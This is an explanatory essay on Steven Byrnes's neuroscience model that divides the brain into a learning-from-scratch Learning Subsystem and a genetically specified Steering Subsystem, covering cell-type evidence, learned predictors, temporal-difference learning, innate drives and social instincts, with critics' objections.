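# Steven Byrnes's model of the brain's Learning Subsystem and Steering Subsystem

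## The two subsystems and the evidence for dividing the brain this way

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles perception, language and planning. According to Byrnes, the Learning Subsystem holds nothing useful until it has learned. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which lie deep at its base. The genome specifies the Steering Subsystem's circuits, which, among other jobs, send the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

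Byrnes sets out the model in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts last revised in January 2026. He asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, if it were built on the brain's principles of learning. Six of the posts cover neuroscience because he thinks the answer depends on where human motives come from. He holds that all human motives, including compassion and the wish for justice, trace back directly or indirectly to the Steering Subsystem.

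The model uses two concepts from machine learning. Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning to choose whatever leads to more reward, and the reward function is the rule that assigns the reward. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learn its entire style of play from those two numbers. The same algorithm gets good at Go when given a different reward function and board. Byrnes thinks brains work in roughly this way. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex run similar learning algorithms, yet people become skilled at managing their social standing and squirrels at burying nuts, mostly because the two brainstems reward different things, though he calls this version oversimplified. He calls a term in the brain's reward function an innate drive, which is a genetically specified circuit that makes something rewarding or aversive in itself.

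### Learning from scratch

Byrnes assigns each brain structure to a subsystem according to how it gets its contents. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if it starts with random or empty contents. At first, its outputs help the animal no more than random outputs would, and they become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights and a blank flash drive both fit this definition.

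A brain area that learns from scratch can still get its learning rules, large-scale wiring diagram and settings such as learning rates from the genome, so "learning from scratch" does not mean a blank slate. Byrnes says the cortex would qualify even if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. The phrase also doesn't imply that nurture matters more than nature. For example, a bird's brainstem might innately judge whether a song is good without containing instructions for singing one. A learning-from-scratch area could work out how to sing it by trial and error, and people would still call the song innate.

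Plasticity, the brain's general capacity for lasting change, is also distinct from the kind of learning that defines the Learning Subsystem. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. The circuit changes with experience, but it is in effect a counter, and there is no reason to expect a million more parameters to improve it.

By this test Byrnes puts three large structures in the Learning Subsystem:

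- the whole cortex, in a broad sense that takes in the hippocampus and part of the amygdala;
- the extended striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala;
- the cerebellum.

The Learning Subsystem's cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and its cerebellum about 10%. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and some small neighbours, such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum. Until July 2024, Byrnes counted the entire telencephalon (cortex, striatum and pallidum) and the thalamus as learning from scratch, which put the share of the brain that does so at 96%. He then removed the pallidum and the thalamus, because parts of the pallidum seemed to him like an extension of the brainstem and the thalamus has functions besides serving the cortex. A structure's evolutionary age and position in the skull do not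 determine which subsystem it belongs to.

Byrnes describes the contents of the Steering Subsystem with the software term "business logic", which means code that carries out specific real-world requirements, like the rules in a tax-filing program. Such rules don't follow from a general principle, so somebody has to write each one. The brain's equivalents would be rules like "release digestive enzymes when eating" or "after repeated dangerous salt shortages, raise the baseline appetite for salt". Some of these rules train the Learning Subsystem. The rest trigger actions directly, which makes sense when an animal needs a behaviour at birth or would die from a single mistake.

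### Why each subsystem needs its own senses

Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Taste signals go to both a patch of cortex and a nucleus in the medulla. Byrnes thinks this doubling is good engineering and says he would build two sensory systems into an AGI. The neuroscientist David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats it as a sign of clumsy design.

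In Byrnes's example, a mouse has to run the first time it sees a diving hawk. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of the visual field often means a diving bird, so the genome must connect a detector for such shapes to a circuit for running away.

In mice, a bird-detecting circuit in the brainstem connects directly to a running-away circuit, also in the brainstem. The genome specifies this connection, so the detector has to be in tissue where genes determine what each cell responds to. The visual cortex would not work, because it starts out random and gradually learns whatever patterns the eyes deliver. Some group of its neurons may or may not come to respond to expanding dark shapes. If one does, its location depends on the random starting state and on what that mouse has seen, so it differs from one mouse to the next. The genome is fixed before any of this happens and therefore could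 not specify which cortical neurons to connect to the running-away circuit.

The cortex's separate processing of sensory input is also useful, because no inherited list of detectors could cover handwriting or traffic lights. But because of this division, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to anything the cortex has learned, such as the concepts of debt, popularity or soy sauce. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, link the two.

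If the visual cortex learns from scratch, innate visual reactions need a detector somewhere else. The superior colliculus could be that detector, but its existence doesn't show that the cortex learns from scratch, because a brain whose cortex held some inherited content could have one too. By the same reasoning, every sense that triggers innate reactions should have a route to the hypothalamus or brainstem that avoids the learning areas. The evidence on smell casts some doubt on this prediction.

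### Flies, frogs and random wiring

Fruit flies match the prediction well. Their odour signals go to the mushroom body, a centre for learned associations, and separately to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. Byrnes suspects that the mushroom body and the cortex descend from a common precursor, which would make the two-part plan older than the split between insects and vertebrates some 700 million years ago.

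The mushroom body also supplies his most direct argument for learning from scratch. Each of its Kenyon cells combines a few incoming signals, and the combinations differ even between genetically identical flies. If the combinations are random, natural selection can't set in advance how downstream neurons should respond to them, so those neurons have to learn what the combinations mean. Byrnes thinks the granule cells of the cerebellum, hippocampus and much of the cortex do the same job. An adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and he finds it hard to see how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each one's connections. He is unsure about the experimental evidence in vertebrates. A commenter with a background in the field objected that connections between layers of the cortex are far from random, so the argument is stronger for flies and the cerebellum than for the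 cortex, where most of the dispute lies.

Another piece of evidence is the relative size of the telencephalon, which overlaps heavily with the Learning Subsystem. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Byrnes reads this as a sign that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour requires a hugely scaled-up learning system. The ranking is suggestive, but a large cortex full of inherited modules would produce the same percentages.

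### Counting cell types

The most substantial outside support comes from Chen and Macosko (2026), two researchers at the Broad Institute. Their paper, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviews the first complete cell atlases of the mouse brain. The teams behind those atlases measured which genes were active in individual cells, sorted the cells into types by that profile and mapped where each type occurs in the brain. The atlases show the greatest variety of neurons in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be the most varied region, and one prominent estimate gave it as many as 1,000 cell types.

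Chen and Macosko compared the number of neurons in each region with the number of distinct types there. Their claim takes the form of a power law,

$$T \propto N^{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in a region and $T$ the number of cell types. In the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum $k$ is below 1: these regions grow by stamping out more copies of the same few units, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum $k$ is above 1, so a region with twice the neurons has more than twice the types.

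Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's division and his business-logic analogy to explain the difference. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to fire dozens of head muscles in order while adjusting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Hundreds of such routines, each with its own inputs and timing, would need hundreds of specialised circuits, whereas a general-purpose learner would need only more copies of the same circuitry.

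This evidence is only partly independent of Byrnes. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help during the writing. The counts of cell types come from atlases published in 2023, one of them by Chen and colleagues. Sorting cells by gene activity does not presuppose Byrnes's division, but the interpretation of the counts does draw on it. The counts fit a Steering Subsystem full of specialized circuits very well, but they do not show that the cortex starts out random, since a repetitive tissue could still come with useful connections already in place. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

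Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which researchers stimulated parts of the Steering Subsystem directly. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like the state of social isolation. For people, they list despair, shame, extreme generosity and déjà vu, but the human evidence is limited. For shame, they rely on *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022), a study of a single patient, though it checked the effect against sham stimulation and different doses. For generosity, they cite a case series about Parkinson's disease and dopamine, which is quite different from stimulating the hypothalamus with an electrode.

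Stimulating the Learning Subsystem evokes emotions too. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* reports depression in three patients from stimulation of the hippocampus and the insula, an area of cortex. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating the basolateral amygdala made two patients euphoric. These results are compatible with Byrnes's model, because activity in the Learning Subsystem should reach the hypothalamus and trigger reactions there. But this means that human stimulation studies alone cannot show whether a stimulated area produces a feeling or only relays signals to the area that does. The rodent work is better evidence because it links particular drives to particular cell types.

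### Is this the triune brain again?

Readers may be suspicious of this division because it resembles the "lizard brain" theory, which specialists have abandoned. Paul MacLean proposed that theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and Carl Sagan popularised it. It held that evolution had added three layers to the brain one after another: a reptilian core, a limbic system for emotion and a neocortex for reason. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

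Byrnes agrees that MacLean's triune brain theory is rubbish and concedes that his own looks a bit like it. He keeps the idea of two cooperating systems but drops the evolutionary history. Jeff Hawkins, who tells a similar story, still speaks of an "old brain" and a "new brain", but Byrnes thinks both subsystems are ancient and have expanded enormously over time. Byrnes also groups brain regions differently from MacLean, who put the basal ganglia with the brainstem, and the hypothalamus with the amygdala and hippocampus. Byrnes puts the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, with the cortex, and the hypothalamus with the brainstem.

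The most important difference for Byrnes's theory is where motives come from. The popular version of the triune brain attributes base urges to lower parts of the brain and noble aims to higher ones. Byrnes assigns both to the Steering Subsystem, and Chen and Macosko follow him, listing compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives. The objection therefore does not refute his division, though it is fair against many people who have drawn similar ones.

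### Where does curiosity come from?

Curiosity doesn't clearly belong on that list. A reader of the series asked Byrnes whether curiosity might arise from how the cortex and neighbouring structures are organised, for instance as a motivation to reduce prediction error, with no special contribution from the hypothalamus or brainstem.

Byrnes replied that the cortex certainly learns by adjusting its connections when its predictions fail, but that this does not require the animal to want better predictions. An animal that wanted only better predictions could sit in a dark room all day, and animals mostly seek out novelty instead. He conceded more about where curiosity is located. Signals from the cortex and its neighbours surely feed into the calculation of reward, he said, and some circuit must determine how a particular kind of activity there affects reward. If the crucial part is a connection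 that starts in the cortex and ends in the brainstem, assigning the circuit to one region or the other is partly arbitrary. In every example he had seen, though, it made more sense to count it with the hypothalamus and brainstem.

That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that "all motivation comes from the Steering Subsystem" by making it partly a matter of definition. Whatever innate rule turns brain activity into reward now counts as steering, so the claim is less about places in the brain than it sounds. The firmer claim is that such a rule must exist and that learning alone does not produce it.

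### Innate content in the cortex

The objection that could seriously weaken the model is that parts of the cortex contain useful content from the start. Many evolutionary psychologists believe this, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as do researchers who describe evolution as a kind of "pretraining" for the brain. Byrnes counts many computational modellers on his side, along with a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms that draws nearly the same boundary as his. He says it is hard to tell what most neuroscientists think, because few of them frame the question this way.

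Face recognition is the classic test of Byrnes's division, and the evidence supports him fairly well. Newborn monkeys prefer to look at face-like images, which suggests inherited knowledge of faces. Yet according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the face areas of the cortex are absent in newborn macaques and develop only with experience of faces. Byrnes credits the early preference to the brainstem. But the cortex already has some structure at birth. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* describes a coarse map of the visual field in newborn monkeys, in which the regions that will later respond to faces already favour the centre of gaze. Selectivity for faces appears at around six months. Byrnes's definition allows him to class the map as architecture.

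The evidence from human infants is more open to dispute. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* found distinct responses to faces and scenes at four to six months, which means this organisation is either innate or forms very early. Byrnes generally answers such findings by arguing that even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of training data.

Byrnes extends the same answer to the period before birth. The reader who disputed random wiring pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex already prefer edges of a particular orientation in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes asked whether this holds without retinal waves, the spontaneous bursts of activity in the eye before it opens, which the cortex could learn from. The reader replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially. That helps Byrnes, but counting learning in the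 womb also makes his hypothesis harder to refute. A competent newborn cortex no longer contradicts it, and an experimenter has to show that the competence did not depend on any earlier activity.

Smell comes closest to meeting that standard. Mice avoid the odour of a fox even if they have never met one. *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* showed that unlearned attraction and aversion to odours both need a stereotyped circuit from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala, which Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) used light to activate neurons in this region. Mice moved away when the neurons were at the front and approached when they were at the back. The front connects preferentially to the medial amygdala and the back to the nucleus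 accumbens, and blocking these pathways impaired the innate reactions.

Some of their data fit Byrnes's model. They recorded 345 neurons while mice smelled two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours, and the activity indicated which odour was present but not whether it was good or bad. The front and back of the region responded to the same odours in similar proportions. The region therefore does not look like a simple row of inherited smell detectors, although its outputs do seem to come with a meaning attached.

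In the second post, Byrnes answers in general terms that he would not be surprised by minor exceptions, such as a small nucleus that runs a useful behaviour without learning it first. He had already worried about smell in a 2023 post, *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, where he gave 60% odds that a closer look would make him move the medial amygdala to the Steering Subsystem. He also looked for a bypass and later found two candidates. One is a reported direct connection from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus. The other is the necklace glomeruli, an unusual patch of the bulb that projects to an area he already counted as part of the Steering Subsystem.

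Neither repair fully explains the newer findings. Moving the medial amygdala would explain where the aversive pathway ends, but not the cortical region that feeds it, nor attraction, which runs through the nucleus accumbens. A bypass could explain why Howe and colleagues found the cell types they tested only partly necessary, but not why stimulating the cortical region is enough to make a mouse approach or retreat. The obvious remaining option is to move this piece of the amygdala to the Steering Subsystem as well. It is small, so the 90% figure would still hold. But being part of the cortex would then no longer guarantee learning from scratch, and each further patch of cortex would need its own evidence.

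## How an innate reward becomes a learned want

People want things such as a particular cake or a law degree, although evolution could not have built a concept of either into the innate circuits of the hypothalamus. Byrnes explains such wants with a loop between the two subsystems. The cortex produces a thought, learned predictors translate it into terms that innate circuits can use, and those circuits return a signal that either sustains the thought or ends it. He presents the loop as his own belief, not as the consensus of neuroscientists.

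### The loop, part by part

The loop starts in the Thought Generator, which Byrnes locates roughly in the cortex. He counts whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment as a thought, whether it is a memory, a plan or a command to stand up. What a person perceives and knows limits which thoughts are possible. For example, someone at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot think that they are looking at one. Within those limits, reinforcement learning shapes which thought comes up.

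Thought Assessors then predict what the thought implies. Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the extended striatum, each predicting one signal from the Steering Subsystem. Most of the striatum predicts whether a thought is good or bad overall. Smaller areas in the amygdala, lateral septum and nucleus accumbens predict bodily reactions such as goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol.

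Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard. The genome fixes the meaning of each line, so it can connect the "sweet taste coming" line to an innate circuit. It could not do this with the neurons for "cake", because cortical neurons come to represent different things in different people.

The hypothalamus and brainstem combine the scorecard with their own information, such as pain, hunger and what the brainstem's senses detect. They respond with hormones, reflexes, training signals and valence, which is Byrnes's name for the signal that marks the current thought as worth keeping or dropping, all things considered. A thought with strongly positive valence persists, calls up follow-up thoughts and can move muscles. If the valence is strongly negative, the thought vanishes and the cortex produces another.

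In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses and a critic estimates how well things will go. In these terms, the Thought Generator is the actor plus a model of the world, and the Thought Assessor for valence is the critic.

People often compare options by thinking of them in turn. Someone decides to go to the gym, thinks of the café instead, and keeps whichever thought gets the higher valence. Byrnes argues that the two thoughts can't fully occur at once because they need different patterns of activity in the same neurons. Recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze fit this idea, since the activity represents first one route and then the other. Byrnes applies the same mechanism to severe depression in his reply to a series of psychology posts by the bloggers SlimeMoldTimeMold, suggesting that every thought then has negative valence, so no plan lasts long enough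 to get the person out of bed.

### The predictor as an algorithm

The Thought Assessors are built from a simpler component, which Byrnes introduces in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*. His example is a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later gets hit in the face. After a few repetitions, the golfer flinches at the shout.

The predictor behind this flinch has two inputs and one output. The first input is context, which can be any signals from elsewhere in the brain, relevant or not. The output is the prediction. The second input is the supervisor, a signal that arrives a moment later and shows what the output should have been. The algorithm finds the context signals that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does, and strengthens their connections to the output. A standard textbook rule for doing this is

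$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(S - P)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of context signal $i$, $w_i$ the weight of its connection, $P$ the prediction, $S$ the supervisor's later value and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Context signals that were silent don't change their weights, and a correct prediction changes nothing.

This is supervised learning, in which the correction contains the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the learner gets only a score and has to find improvements by trial and error. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever a right answer was available. A right answer is available for a flinch, because the blow shows when the flinch should have come, but none is available to a mathematician whose proof has failed.

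Unlike an innate reflex, a learned predictor can also respond to learned concepts. The thought "I am playing golf" can serve as context for a flinch, and the thought of kittens shivering in the rain can do the same for crying. The neurons that represent the kittens help a person recognise and reason about them, and also send signals to a Thought Assessor that has learned to predict tears.

### Overriding the prediction or sending it back

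A predictor that forecasts 0.3 seconds ahead is little help with a task such as planning dinner. Byrnes extends its range by having the Steering Subsystem switch between two kinds of correction.

In what Byrnes calls override mode, the Steering Subsystem sends a signal based on its own information. For example, if there is food in the mouth and too little digestive enzyme, an innate circuit triggers the release of more enzyme and trains the predictor to trigger it sooner. In defer-to-predictor mode, the Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence of its own, so it acts on the prediction and sends the same value back as the correction.

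The predictor learns nothing from receiving its own prediction back while the context stays the same. When the context changes, the new prediction corrects the one just before it. If someone decides to go out for lunch and the enzyme prediction rises, the rise trains the predictor to respond slightly earlier next time. Over many such steps, it learns to predict what the next override will be, even if it is minutes away.

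Machine-learning researchers know a close relative of this process as temporal-difference (TD) learning. Its error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V' - V,$$

or reward + γ × next value − current value. A value here is a prediction of future reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate, to the current value. When there is no reward, the next prediction supplies the whole correction, as in defer-to-predictor mode.

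Byrnes's version differs from the textbook in several respects, including what a value estimates. The textbook formula adds the reward to the next value, so a value estimates the discounted total of all future rewards. Byrnes's circuit mostly uses either the reward or the next value, so its value estimates only the next override. The difference disappears in a game of Go that gives a single reward at the end. It matters for a stubbed toe, because forty seconds of pain don't seem to him twice as bad as twenty, which is hard to explain if a value adds up the pain over time. He admits that a total with a more complicated reward rule could produce the same result, and he suspects that the brain does something in between.

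TD learning handles long delays poorly because information moves back only one step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds a step, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take roughly ten million holidays. Byrnes answers that some thoughts last through the delay. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can give it value. This is a good answer, but it requires the cortex to have already formed a concept that spans the delay.

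Byrnes's best illustration of an override comes from a story by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about fifteen minutes, until the fear suddenly disappeared for good. Byrnes thinks the fear predictors kept firing because nothing in the situation had changed, until an innate circuit that limits how long the body stays on alert forced the reaction to stop, and the resulting error retrained the predictors. The story fits the circuit well, but it is one man's recollection, and Byrnes has only reasoned through the algorithm, not simulated it.

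### From a first taste to a trip to the bakery

Byrnes's example of a learned want is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. A person who has never heard of it takes a bite. Innate circuits detect sugar and fat in the mouth and override the valence prediction with a strongly positive signal. The concept "eating prinsesstårta" is active in the cortex then, so the valence predictor learns to associate that concept with high valence.

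In an invented example, each tasting gives a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the next value is 0 because nothing of value follows the last bite.

| Tasting | Prediction before | Error | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Some weeks later, at home, this person thinks, "I could go to the bakery and buy a prinsesstårta." The thought includes the idea of eating the cake, so if that concept is fully active, the valence prediction is 8.75. The Steering Subsystem has no evidence against the prediction and sends it back as the actual valence. If the thought of staying on the sofa gets only 3, the person chooses the bakery. The plan stays in mind and leads to further thoughts, such as when the shop closes.

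So the plan is motivating before any cake is eaten, and its valence stays positive throughout the walk to the bakery, before the person tastes anything sweet. The cortex's model of the world keeps the plan realistic. Waiting on the sofa for a cake to appear would take less effort, but the model doesn't predict that waiting leads to eating cake, so the thought of waiting gets little value from the idea of eating cake.

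The bakery can also acquire value. Suppose the sight of its sign starts with a value of 0 and brings the cake to mind. With γ set to 1, the error is 0 + 8.75 − 0 = 8.75. Adding half of that raises the sign's value to about 4.4, even though the person has eaten nothing.

The hypothalamus receives predictions of a sweet taste and high valence, and it would receive much the same predictions for a mango, so it never needs a concept of cake.

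*Social agency*, a post from May 2026, uses the cake example to illustrate the view that reflexes generalise into rules of thumb, which then generalise into an all-purpose ability to plan. The post tentatively attributes this view to Byrnes and denies that human planning arises this way. The objection applies better to his evolutionary story than to the cake example. He suggests that vertebrate planning descends from something like the swimming of bacteria, which change direction more often when conditions get worse. Within one lifetime, though, his loop can generate and compare thoughts from the start. Cake changes what a person plans for but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, the example assumes a cortex that can already imagine buying a cake, so it cannot show where that ability comes from.

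### The circuit behind "eating when hungry is good"

SlimeMoldTimeMold argue that the brain has no general reward signal, since a first doughnut is rewarding and a tenth is punishing. Byrnes replies that reward is a signal in the brain, not a property of doughnuts, so an innate circuit can reward eating one when hungry but not when full.

The best-studied circuit of this kind involves the AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which excites them. A full gut releases peptide YY and fat cells release leptin, and both hormones inhibit them. The neurons connect to brainstem areas that raise tolerance of pain and reduce the energy spent on keeping warm, both useful to a starving animal. Byrnes thinks the neurons also affect, at least partly indirectly, the conscious feeling of hunger and the systems that make hunger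 seem bad and eating seem good.

His theory depends on this last connection, which he describes less firmly than the rest. The circuit is still a good model of an innate drive. It contains only a few chemical measurements of the body's reserves, and no knowledge of food shops or recipes. Several signals raise or lower its activity, and the effects spread to several systems, unlike a thermostat with one target temperature.

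Innate circuits can also reverse a learned dislike. In what Byrnes calls the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned that a cue came before an unpleasantly salty taste. When they later became short of salt, they were immediately drawn to the cue, before tasting the salt again. If their brains had stored only a single learned value for the cue, it would still have been negative. Byrnes proposes that a separate Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt, and that the Steering Subsystem combined this prediction with the body's need for salt and overrode the negative valence prediction. This seems to be the most persuasive evidence that the brain makes many other predictions alongside valence.

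### What it means to say that all motives start there

The central claim of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* is that all motives originate in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes applies this claim to someone on hunger strike for freedom. He says the wish to eat and the wish for freedom both come from innate drives, which conflict in this case.

Byrnes's main argument is a regress. If we say the striker cares about freedom, and not about ironing banknotes, because freedom leads to something else, we then have to explain why the striker cares about that. Eventually something has to simply feel good or bad, and Byrnes thinks only an innate drive can supply that feeling.

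Prediction alone can't supply motivation either. If people predict that they will sing and then do, their prediction is right, but it would have been just as right if they had predicted dancing and danced. Byrnes compares this to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero. The comparison is fair if human motivation is a form of reinforcement learning, but a critic might dispute that.

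In Byrnes's model, learned values can oppose a future reward, even though earlier rewards created them. The model therefore doesn't imply that people only ever pursue innate rewards. For example, most people who have never taken cocaine don't want to, although they know it would be intensely rewarding. The model predicts this because people evaluate the plan to take cocaine using their present values, which the drug has not yet trained. They have learned from other experiences to associate addiction with ruin and disgrace, so the plan has negative valence. After a first dose, the predictor would update, and the person might well want more.

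By the same logic, a mathematician may refuse a pill that would give them a false memory of proving a great theorem. One commenter objected that a clever enough learner would recognize the reward signal behind the theorem and start wanting the signal. Byrnes answered that understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person addicted to it.

Learned values can also lead a person to alter the innate circuits that helped create them. In another of Byrnes's examples, the Thought Generator produces the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem". The Steering Subsystem receives only a scorecard for this thought, and if its fixed rules give that scorecard a high valence, the plan goes ahead.

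### Millidge on learned values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge puts more weight on what people learn. He argues that primary rewards fall far short of determining human values, and that adults care mostly about abstract concepts, which language helps to shape. In his account, the reward system learns values for points in the cortex's model of the world, so a person can value justice itself and not only pleasant sensations.

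Byrnes doubts that words are central, since people easily value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge replies that by "linguistic" he means high-level concepts in general. Byrnes also counts impressing one's friends as an innate reward, like eating when hungry. Millidge accepts that gaining status brings primary reward, but thinks people pursue it largely through more complex learned values.

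The two accounts overlap. Byrnes says he learned to value integrity through social drives and his own circumstances, and that he now feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he is certain no one will find out. This is a learned value in Millidge's sense, and it has the innate origin that Byrnes describes. Byrnes also agrees that nobody could work out an adult's aims by inspecting the brainstem. His claim about origins is therefore little help in predicting what a given person will value. Predicting that also requires Millidge's account.

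They could still differ on whether a learned value can last without further innate reward. Under the update rule in the cake example, one tasting with no reward would cut the value from 8.75 to about 4.4, and a second would cut it to about 2.2. Byrnes describes a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she has always loved, feels nothing and stops trying. If integrity works the same way, something innate must keep rewarding it, and he would look for that among the drives that respond to other people. A value that lasted for decades with no such reward would be evidence against his model. But it would be hard to show that no reward was present, because in his model a thought alone can trigger one.

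### Would curiosity and empowerment be enough?

In a long exchange with Byrnes, another commenter accepted that motives need an innate source but wanted a much shorter list. This critic argued that the brain's main learning system seeks empowerment, which means maximising the mutual information

$$I(A;S'),$$

where $A$ stands for an agent's actions and $S'$ for the later state of the world. Empowerment is high when an agent can bring about many different outcomes and different actions reliably lead to different ones. Curiosity, or the search for better predictions, would work alongside it.

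On this view, hunger and thirst matter less than they seem to, because they fade once satisfied and so can't drive most learning. Status-seeking needs no drive of its own, since status is influence over other people, which is a kind of empowerment. A baby could learn to speak by finding out which movements of the larynx reliably affect the sounds it hears. The critic still allowed for a few innate emotions, including anger, and for an innate basis for empathy. The critic also acknowledged that, in some data from Atari games and Minecraft, curiosity describes how people play better than empowerment does.

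Byrnes first replied that people usually seek revenge because they feel a burning desire for it, not because they have worked out that a vengeful reputation is useful. They sometimes act on that desire even when it means sacrificing everything else they want. A general drive for control over the future explains this poorly. The critic answered that revenge is just planning while angry, and that anger is innate, but this defends the short list only by adding anger to it.

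He also noted that the strength of social drives varies greatly between psychopaths, autistic people and everyone else, yet people in all these groups can be highly competent. If social motives were by-products of the general learning system, we would expect them to vary with competence, but they don't seem to.

Another reply was that curiosity needs something to direct it. A curious learner could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles, or running a simple pattern-generating program in its head and finding more and more structure in the output. Byrnes therefore thinks human curiosity works with an innate tendency to pay attention to people, perhaps through circuits that respond to the sound of speech. The critic thought this problem affects curiosity but not empowerment, and that a baby surrounded by talking adults will learn about speech anyway.

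Byrnes had offered the fear of death as an example of an innate drive. When the critic pointed out that newborns have no concept of death, he agreed that pain and the avoidance of injury were better examples. He was also very open to the possibility that the two or three most important innate circuits produce the main features of human social instincts, with hundreds of others adding only subtle detail. Their dispute is mainly about how many terms the brain's reward function has. Even a reward function with empowerment as its only term would be consistent with his claim that motives have an innate source, but the hypothalamus would then do far less than he supposes.

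## How social instincts attach to learned concepts

Sugar on the tongue excites taste nerves that run to the brainstem, so the genome can connect those nerves to a reward. No nerve responds specifically to insults. "Nice haircut" can be a compliment or a sneer, and the difference exists only in the listener's learned model of the speaker, the haircut and the recent conversation. Byrnes pictures that model as a huge set of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some states of the model still trigger innate reactions. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how fixed circuits can respond to the right states when the genome can't specify in advance what each pattern will mean.

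Knowing roughly where in the cortex to look wouldn't solve the problem. Hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute may feel nothing like hearing that Fang does, though both thoughts are built from the same kinds of data. Byrnes had been stuck on the problem since 2019, and says he learned neuroscience largely to solve it. He proposes an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a paper he first posted in 2024 and revised in May 2026.

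### A hand in a car door

Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben shut his hand in a car door. In Byrnes's account, her reaction depends on what she learned years earlier from her own injuries.

Interoception is the brain's sense of the state of its own body, and Byrnes counts pain as part of it. Anna's cortex formed a concept of pain from these signals, but the concept had no label that the hypothalamus could use. One of her Thought Assessors takes such bodily concepts as input, and the Steering Subsystem's displeasure signal corrects its predictions. After enough stubbed toes, the predictor has learned which concepts go with displeasure. Byrnes calls this kind of predictor an "interoceptive concept finder" and compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers fit to a network's internal activity to find where it represents something. The cortex has also learned what usually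 accompanies pain, such as cries, winces and fingers caught in doors.

When the door shuts on Ben's hand, four things happen in quick succession:

1. Crude detectors in Anna's brainstem respond to a human shape, a human movement or a human voice. They pick up simple patterns of blobs, motion and sound, and nothing about Ben in particular.
2. The detectors trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. It pulls Anna's eyes and thoughts towards Ben, and for a fraction of a second it withdraws her attention from her own body.
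3. Her concepts of bodily feeling no longer have to match what her own body is doing, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of the thought. The thought is about Ben clutching his hand, and the pain concept becomes active.
4. The concept finder responds to the pain concept as it always does. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes its output on as a separate signal, which amounts to "another person seems to be feeling displeasure".

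So the hypothalamus can respond to Ben's pain without representing Ben, doors or fingers. Byrnes calls the third and fourth steps a transient empathetic simulation, though he says even this name may be too grand. Anna's model of the world only has to associate what she sees with a feeling. She doesn't have to imagine being Ben or feel anything in her own fingers. The mechanism works only for feelings. If Anna pictured Ben looking at a saxophone, no innate circuit could use that information.

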